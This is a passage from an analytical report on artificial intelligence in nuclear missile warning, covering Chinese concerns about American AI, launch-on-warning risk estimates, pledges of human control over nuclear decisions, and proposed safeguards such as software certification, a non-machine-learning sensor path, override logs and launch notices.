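Faster American decisions can reduce the time China has to respond only before launch, because they do not change the missiles' flight time. If American preparations gave China some notice of an attack, it could use that time to move mobile launchers, fit warheads or telephone Washington. A country that stores most of its warheads needs this time more than one whose missiles are always ready. China's concern about losing this notice is therefore reasonable, but early warning satellites cannot restore it because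 they detect missiles only after launch.

American leaders could use the time saved by faster processing to check a warning or to strike sooner, depending on their procedures. Chinese leaders cannot see those procedures and would have difficulty telling which purpose a system served, so a cautious planner in Beijing might assume it was meant for striking sooner.

The last step in the argument is that this fear would push China to fire on weaker evidence. According to *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the Academy's researchers described a choice between launching on warning and risking the whole arsenal. The other accounts of the Times review do not attribute that dilemma to them, so it may be Al Bayan's own interpretation.

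AI is very unlikely to have started China's move towards launch on warning. Defence24 reports that the Pentagon noticed Chinese interest in the idea in 2019, and Zhang dates the new silos to 2020. He attributes the buildup mainly to fear that American strikes and missile defences would leave China unable to retaliate. Advances in AI could reinforce that fear and make the policy harder to reverse.

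### Tracking launchers before they fire

Much of what the Chinese researchers describe has little to do with missile warning. 聯合新聞網 reports that Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China worries the United States could strike as soon as a weapon came out of hiding or began to move. This fear concerns finding missiles before launch, so it applies mainly to mobile launchers, since silos stay in one place and satellites have already photographed them.

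A simple calculation with invented speeds and distances separates the effect of a quick decision from that of good tracking. Suppose the United States sees a launcher once and then loses it. The launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, and each American warhead would destroy any launcher within 3 kilometres. Real roads would narrow the search.

| Decision time | Missile flight | Distance the launcher could cover | Warheads needed to cover the area |
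|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 km | About 100 |
| 90 seconds | 30 minutes | 21 km | About 50 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 km | About 45 |
| 90 seconds | 15 minutes | 11 km | About 14 |

Better tracking threatens mobile missiles more than faster decisions do. Cutting the decision to 90 seconds helps the attacker considerably, especially with a missile fired from a nearby submarine. But if software could predict where the launcher would be when the missile landed, the attacker would need only one warhead, however long the decision took.

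American military planners use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping missiles before they fly, by sabotage, cyber attack or air strike. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a strongly critical article, argues that AI could make such pre-emptive attacks more tempting. It quotes John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as calling the widespread use of AI to find and continuously monitor other countries' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

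There is no public proof that AI can locate China's mobile or hidden missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the Times review reports fears and forecasts, and does not show that AI can already find such missiles. The New Republic mentions one American company whose software got about 25,000 of 32,000 predictions right in 2023, or 78 per cent, but the article does not explain how difficult the predictions were.

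A first strike would also have to find almost all of China's launchers. If the United States located and destroyed 90 of 100 mobile launchers, ten would survive. According to Zhang, Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. By Mao's standard, ten surviving launchers would be more than enough for retaliation.

Missile defence changes that calculation. If the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, it would need 40 of its 44 interceptors to engage ten single-warhead missiles without decoys. Sun identified this combination of AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence as the one China has to assess. Decoys would quickly overwhelm such a small defence, but the example helps explain why Chinese planners worry about good but imperfect tracking.

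### Whether better warning would make both sides safer

The case for using AI in warning is that leaders who trust their sensors have less reason to panic. Hruby and Miller made a version of this argument for the United States, and it partly applies to China as well. A system with few satellites and late radar coverage could easily produce a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983. More satellites and better software would reduce that risk. After a rumour or an explosion at a base, reliable sensors could also reassure leaders that no missiles were coming.

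But whether AI reduces the risk of a mistaken launch depends on the policy China starts from. A country that retaliates only after nuclear explosions will not fire because of a false alarm alone. Suppose that China adopts launch on warning, that a convincing false alarm happens once in 20 years, and that leaders would fire on one such alarm in 100. China would then launch by mistake about once in 2,000 years. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth, the interval would grow to 20,000 years, but the risk would still be higher than under the old policy of waiting for nuclear explosions.

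Chinese planners could answer that the old policy carried a different risk, because an enemy confident of destroying China's missiles on the ground might be more willing to attack. That is a serious argument, and nobody can measure the two risks well enough to compare them. On false alarms alone, the case for better warning is stronger for the United States, which already keeps the option of launching on warning, than for a country still acquiring that option.

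Launch notices could prevent some false alarms without any AI. China told the United States in advance about its September 2024 ICBM test in the Pacific, and it has agreed with Russia to share notice of some launches. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that American officials have pressed for a regular notification arrangement and that China has shown no interest in one.

### Chinese work on AI for warning

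There is little public evidence that China is applying AI to missile warning. The best lead is *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. It finds Chinese interest in fusing data from different kinds of sensor, and optimism that AI can distinguish real alarms from false ones. The foundation warns that fusing the data would undermine dual phenomenology, as a joint model could in the American system.

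China would be especially vulnerable to that problem. For about 17 minutes of the ICBM flight described above, its radars would not detect the missile, and an AI system could assess the alert only from infrared data and any intelligence it received. Operators might mistake a high score during those minutes for confirmation, even though no second sensor had detected the missile. The Jamestown Foundation thinks China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation under early warning counterstrike, so people would still have to decide how much to trust the score.

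Some Chinese researchers share these doubts. According to Clubic, a 2026 study from two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Other work covered by the Times review concerns how AI could help Chinese missiles get past defences, which is a different problem from warning.

The Chinese military's newspaper insists on human control of decisions in general. *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, on the Ukrainian news site UNIAN, summarises research by Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan. He counted 45 articles in the newspaper in 2018 that affirmed the commander's right to make the final decision, and 153 in 2025. The newspaper also often writes about distorted or falsified data. Lim adds that political purges give officers a reason to hide problems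 and exaggerate readiness, a cause the newspaper barely mentions.

His research covers military command as a whole, but the point also applies to early warning. Unlike a satellite's brightness readings, a station's reports about its own faults depend on an officer's honesty. Software that relied on those reports could treat a failing sensor as healthy and give its false alarm too much weight.

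## Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons and what they leave uncovered

Several governments have promised that people, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most machine learning in missile warning would be used before that decision, to filter sensor data, match tracks or score alerts for people to act on. The promises therefore protect against bad warning software only if they also apply to those earlier steps.

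### American policy and law

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is important because attack assessments inform the president about a missile attack. The review is executive policy, so a later administration can change it without approval from Congress.

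No new posture review appears to have replaced the 2022 one. The Pentagon is revising its guidance on nuclear use, but Elbridge Colby, its under secretary for policy, said this was not a similarly broad review, according to Newsbomb's Greek summary of a *Washington Times* report. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the new guidance repeats the promise of human control.

Congress addressed the subject in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's main sentence, which says that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three ways this could happen: through the functioning of weapons, through "the validation of communications from command authorities", and through weakening the principle that people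 must act to carry out a president's decision. Validation here means checking that an order sent down from leaders is genuine, whereas in missile warning it applies to reports sent up to them.

Section 1638 is law, but it has little force. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it under a title that begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion. The policy statement uses "should" and sets no penalty. Its supporters also did not intend to keep AI out of warning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning while people keep the final decision on nuclear use. STRATCOM's commander took a similar position in his 2025 statement to Congress, calling AI central to modernising NC3.

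Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 that may lead to stronger laws to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

### What China and the United States have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the American wording. The affirmation was the two countries' first such statement, but it is a political commitment and not a treaty.

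President Donald Trump's administration has since made broader claims, with less in writing to support them. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said the agreement meant that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version might cover an attack assessment, but the second probably would not, since an assessment does not launch an operation. No official text settles the question. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

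The United States and China have a written agreement to keep talking. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts both governments published. In November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

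Russia joined China and the United States for a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but mentions neither AI nor missile warning. It has no timetable, and President Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

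### The vote at the United Nations

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

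Unlike the Biden–Xi statement, the resolution directly addresses bad information. Its preamble lists malfunction, intrusion, automation bias and misleading outputs among the ways AI could contribute to an accidental nuclear strike. It also warns that AI could shorten the time available to respond.

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its record. Mexico led the work on the draft. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. All the nuclear weapon states either abstained or opposed it, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The resolution does not bind states, and the governments that would have to carry it out did not support it.

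Some of those governments had already made similar promises. The preamble takes note of the Biden–Xi statement and of a British and French policy of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Yet none of the four countries (the United States, China, Britain and France) voted for the resolution. A government can accept human control as its own policy without wanting the Assembly to demand it or ask for evidence. The American delegation objected to a second resolution on military AI in general, calling it a step towards "a global governance regime". The Arms Control Association considers the American vote on nuclear command consistent with that objection.

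The resolution also put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious move to reduce risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

### Which steps each text covers

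The table compares the four written texts with the steps from sensor to launch order.

| Step | 2022 posture review | Biden–Xi statement | Section 1638 | UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software filters the sensor data | Only if the step is "critical to informing" the president | No | Not by name | Yes, if warning counts as part of NC3 |
| A crew validates and releases a report | Probably | No | Not by name | Yes, on the same condition |
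| NORAD judges whether there is an attack | Yes | No | Not by name | Yes, on the same condition |
| The president decides whether to fire | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Crews check and carry out the order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The Biden–Xi statement protects the decision to launch but barely addresses the software that shapes the assessment beforehand, and the same is largely true of section 1638. The posture review, the British and French policy and the UN resolution all go further than the launch decision, so critics are wrong about these when they argue, as they often do, that the pledges neglect such software.

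Even the broader texts may not cover every system used for missile warning. The United States counts warning as part of NC3, but the resolution does not define the term, so another country could treat its warning satellites and radars as separate from NC3. The fusion software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026 is not part of ITW/AA. Even if its alerts influenced officers at NORAD, the Pentagon could argue that the software was outside nuclear command.

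None of the texts defines adequate human control of an assessment, either. They do not specify what data an officer must see, how long the officer must have to check it, or how often the software may be wrong. A program that hid the tracks it judged false could discard a real missile without the officer seeing it. The officer would still approve every report that left the station, so the Pentagon could say that a human was in the loop.

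Human control of the final decision also leaves the president dependent on the assessment. The expected rate of mistaken launches is

false assessments per year × chance that the president fires on one.

Suppose officers wrongly report an attack with high confidence once in 50 years, and a president would fire on one such report in 100. A mistaken launch would then happen about once in 5,000 years. If poor software doubled the number of false reports and a convincing display made presidents fire on one in 20, the interval would fall to about 500 years. A person would decide whether to launch in both cases, so neither would break a government's pledge of human control.

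Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war.

American operating rules do more to control the assessment than the pledges do. For example, the 2004 directive on regional warning required a person to review each report before release. But commanders can rewrite such rules, and outsiders usually learn of changes years later, if at all.

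### Certifying warning software and controlling changes

Certification would require an independent team to test warning software before it entered service, and change control would require another test after every update. The warning system already has configuration control, but there appears to be no public rule on when a retrained model counts as a new program.

The main benefit would be to catch new mistakes that a better average hides. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 recorded events wrong, and its replacement gets only 80 wrong. The replacement may have corrected 60 of the old errors and made 40 new ones. If one of the new errors was a missed ICBM, a tester who examined every changed answer could find it, but one who saw only the totals would approve the replacement.

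The Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigned for a broader version of this idea, an independent "failsafe review" of nuclear systems. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered such a review that included ITW/AA. A single review could find weak procedures, but it would not test later software updates.

One objection is that testing would cause delays. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program misses no more than one launch in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 launches without a miss. They can replay old recordings quickly, but live data arrives slowly. Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley. At that rate, with two shifts a day, a live trial would take between 75 and 250 days. Developers who updated the software every few months might never finish a trial before the next version was ready. Commanders would also need an exception for urgent repairs,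 which could become a way to avoid the tests.

Certification also cannot show how software would perform in a nuclear attack, since nobody has recorded one. A certificate might make officers trust the software more than the tests justify. It should therefore list the conditions the testers covered, such as the missile types, the satellites and the largest simulated raid.

### A sensor path without machine learning

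Another safeguard would be to keep one route from each sensor to the officers that uses only conventional software. That software could detect bright, moving spots with fixed rules and show them on a separate display. If a trained model misclassified glint as a missile, or an infrared alert influenced how a fusion program interpreted radar data, officers could check the result against that display.

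The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence for this proposal, because direct sensor data helped officers reject what the main computers showed. No government appears to have publicly promised to give officers such direct access. The Jamestown Foundation, one of several outside analysts worried about the same problem, warned that fusing China's sensor data could undermine dual phenomenology.

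A second path would be most useful for large missiles, because an ICBM's plume is so bright that a conventional program with fixed rules should rarely miss it. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the conventional program misses 1 per cent of real ICBMs and reports nothing for 95 per cent of the learned program's false alarms, then a launch reported only by the learned program has its odds of being real multiplied by 0.01/0.95, or about one ninety-fifth. If the conventional program misses 40 per cent of small missiles, the odds fall only to about 40 per cent of what they were.

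Conventional software also makes mistakes, and an early Soviet system of that kind produced the false alarm of 1983. Both paths would depend on the same satellite, so a faulty detector could cause errors in both. The Space Force would also have to maintain two sets of software indefinitely, and officers would need a rule for what to do when the two gave different results. For strategic warning, the added burden seems justified, because the conventional path has an easier task and the consequences of a shared error are far worse.

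### Recording when officers overrule the software

A log could record the software's answer, the officer's judgement, the time of each and the reason for any disagreement. If officers entered their judgement before seeing the software's answer, the log would also show how often they changed their minds to match it. Supervisors could use the log to find crews who accept the software's answers too readily and software that gives too many false alarms.

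The closest proposal in Congress is in the House version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. It would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026, before the Senate had begun debating its own version. Such a programme would probably record failures only after someone noticed them, so it would miss cases in which an officer wrongly agreed with the software and nobody found out.

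Logs would take time to become useful. If the software got one report in 1,000 wrong, and a crew position handled 20 reports in each of two daily shifts, that position would receive about 15 wrong reports a year. If officers caught three of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. Several years of records, or records from several stations, would narrow that range.

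Officers may also fear that commanders will use the log against them. After the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director. An officer who expected the same treatment might find it safer to agree with the software, because an error is easier to defend if the software made it too. Investigators could reduce this fear by keeping training logs separate from disciplinary records, but they could hardly promise to ignore the log after a disaster.

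### Launch notices

A test and an attack can look the same in flight, a problem that launch notices address and better sensors cannot solve. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to give the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia took over the Soviet commitment. Members of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, are expected to give notice of missile and space launches, but China has not joined.

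Such a notice might have prevented the conference over Soviet submarine missiles in March 1980. The 1988 agreement would not have covered the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, because it was neither an American launch nor a military missile. Norway sent a notice anyway, but it did not reach the Russian radar crew. Any new arrangement would have to cover research rockets and reliably get the notice onto the crew's display.

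The Pentagon supports a regular arrangement with China, but China has shown no interest. The risk-reduction dialogue promised in Shenzhen could take up the idea, since each of the three countries at the summit already exchanges some notices with at least one of the others.

Notices of missile tests have a drawback for the country that sends them, because a rival learns when to position ships and aircraft to record the test and could later train its classifiers on the recordings. An attacker could also announce a test to disguise a real strike, so a launch should no longer be treated as the announced test if a second rocket appears or the first turns towards a city.

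### Sharing warning procedures

Governments could also tell each other how many kinds of sensor must confirm a warning, who reviews the software's output and how they use any time the software saves. This might prevent a rival from mistaking faster warning for preparation to strike first, which is one of the Chinese concerns about American AI.

The UN resolution urges nuclear-armed states to tell "relevant forums" how they keep AI under human control, as far as national security allows. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. War on the Rocks describes the new US–China dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to make rivals more transparent to each other.

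The incident channel could be useful if a false alarm had visible effects, such as bombers starting their engines. Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, but neither government has said publicly whether a false missile warning would count. The channel would be less useful during the alarm itself. Defence Secretary Brown said officers rejected the November 1979 warning in less than six minutes, and agreeing on and sending a message to Moscow might have taken longer.

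Current American policy is an obstacle to sharing much more. At a STRATCOM conference in 2026, Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby said that rivalry between great powers required the Pentagon to be "a little bit more careful about what we say" (Colby, 2026). The Pentagon has good reason for caution, because an enemy who knew the exact detection thresholds could plan an attack to stay below them. The United States and Russia agreed on a joint centre for exchanging warning data, but it never opened. A government could describe the order of its checks while keeping its thresholds secret, but its rival could not confirm that officers carried out the checks as described.
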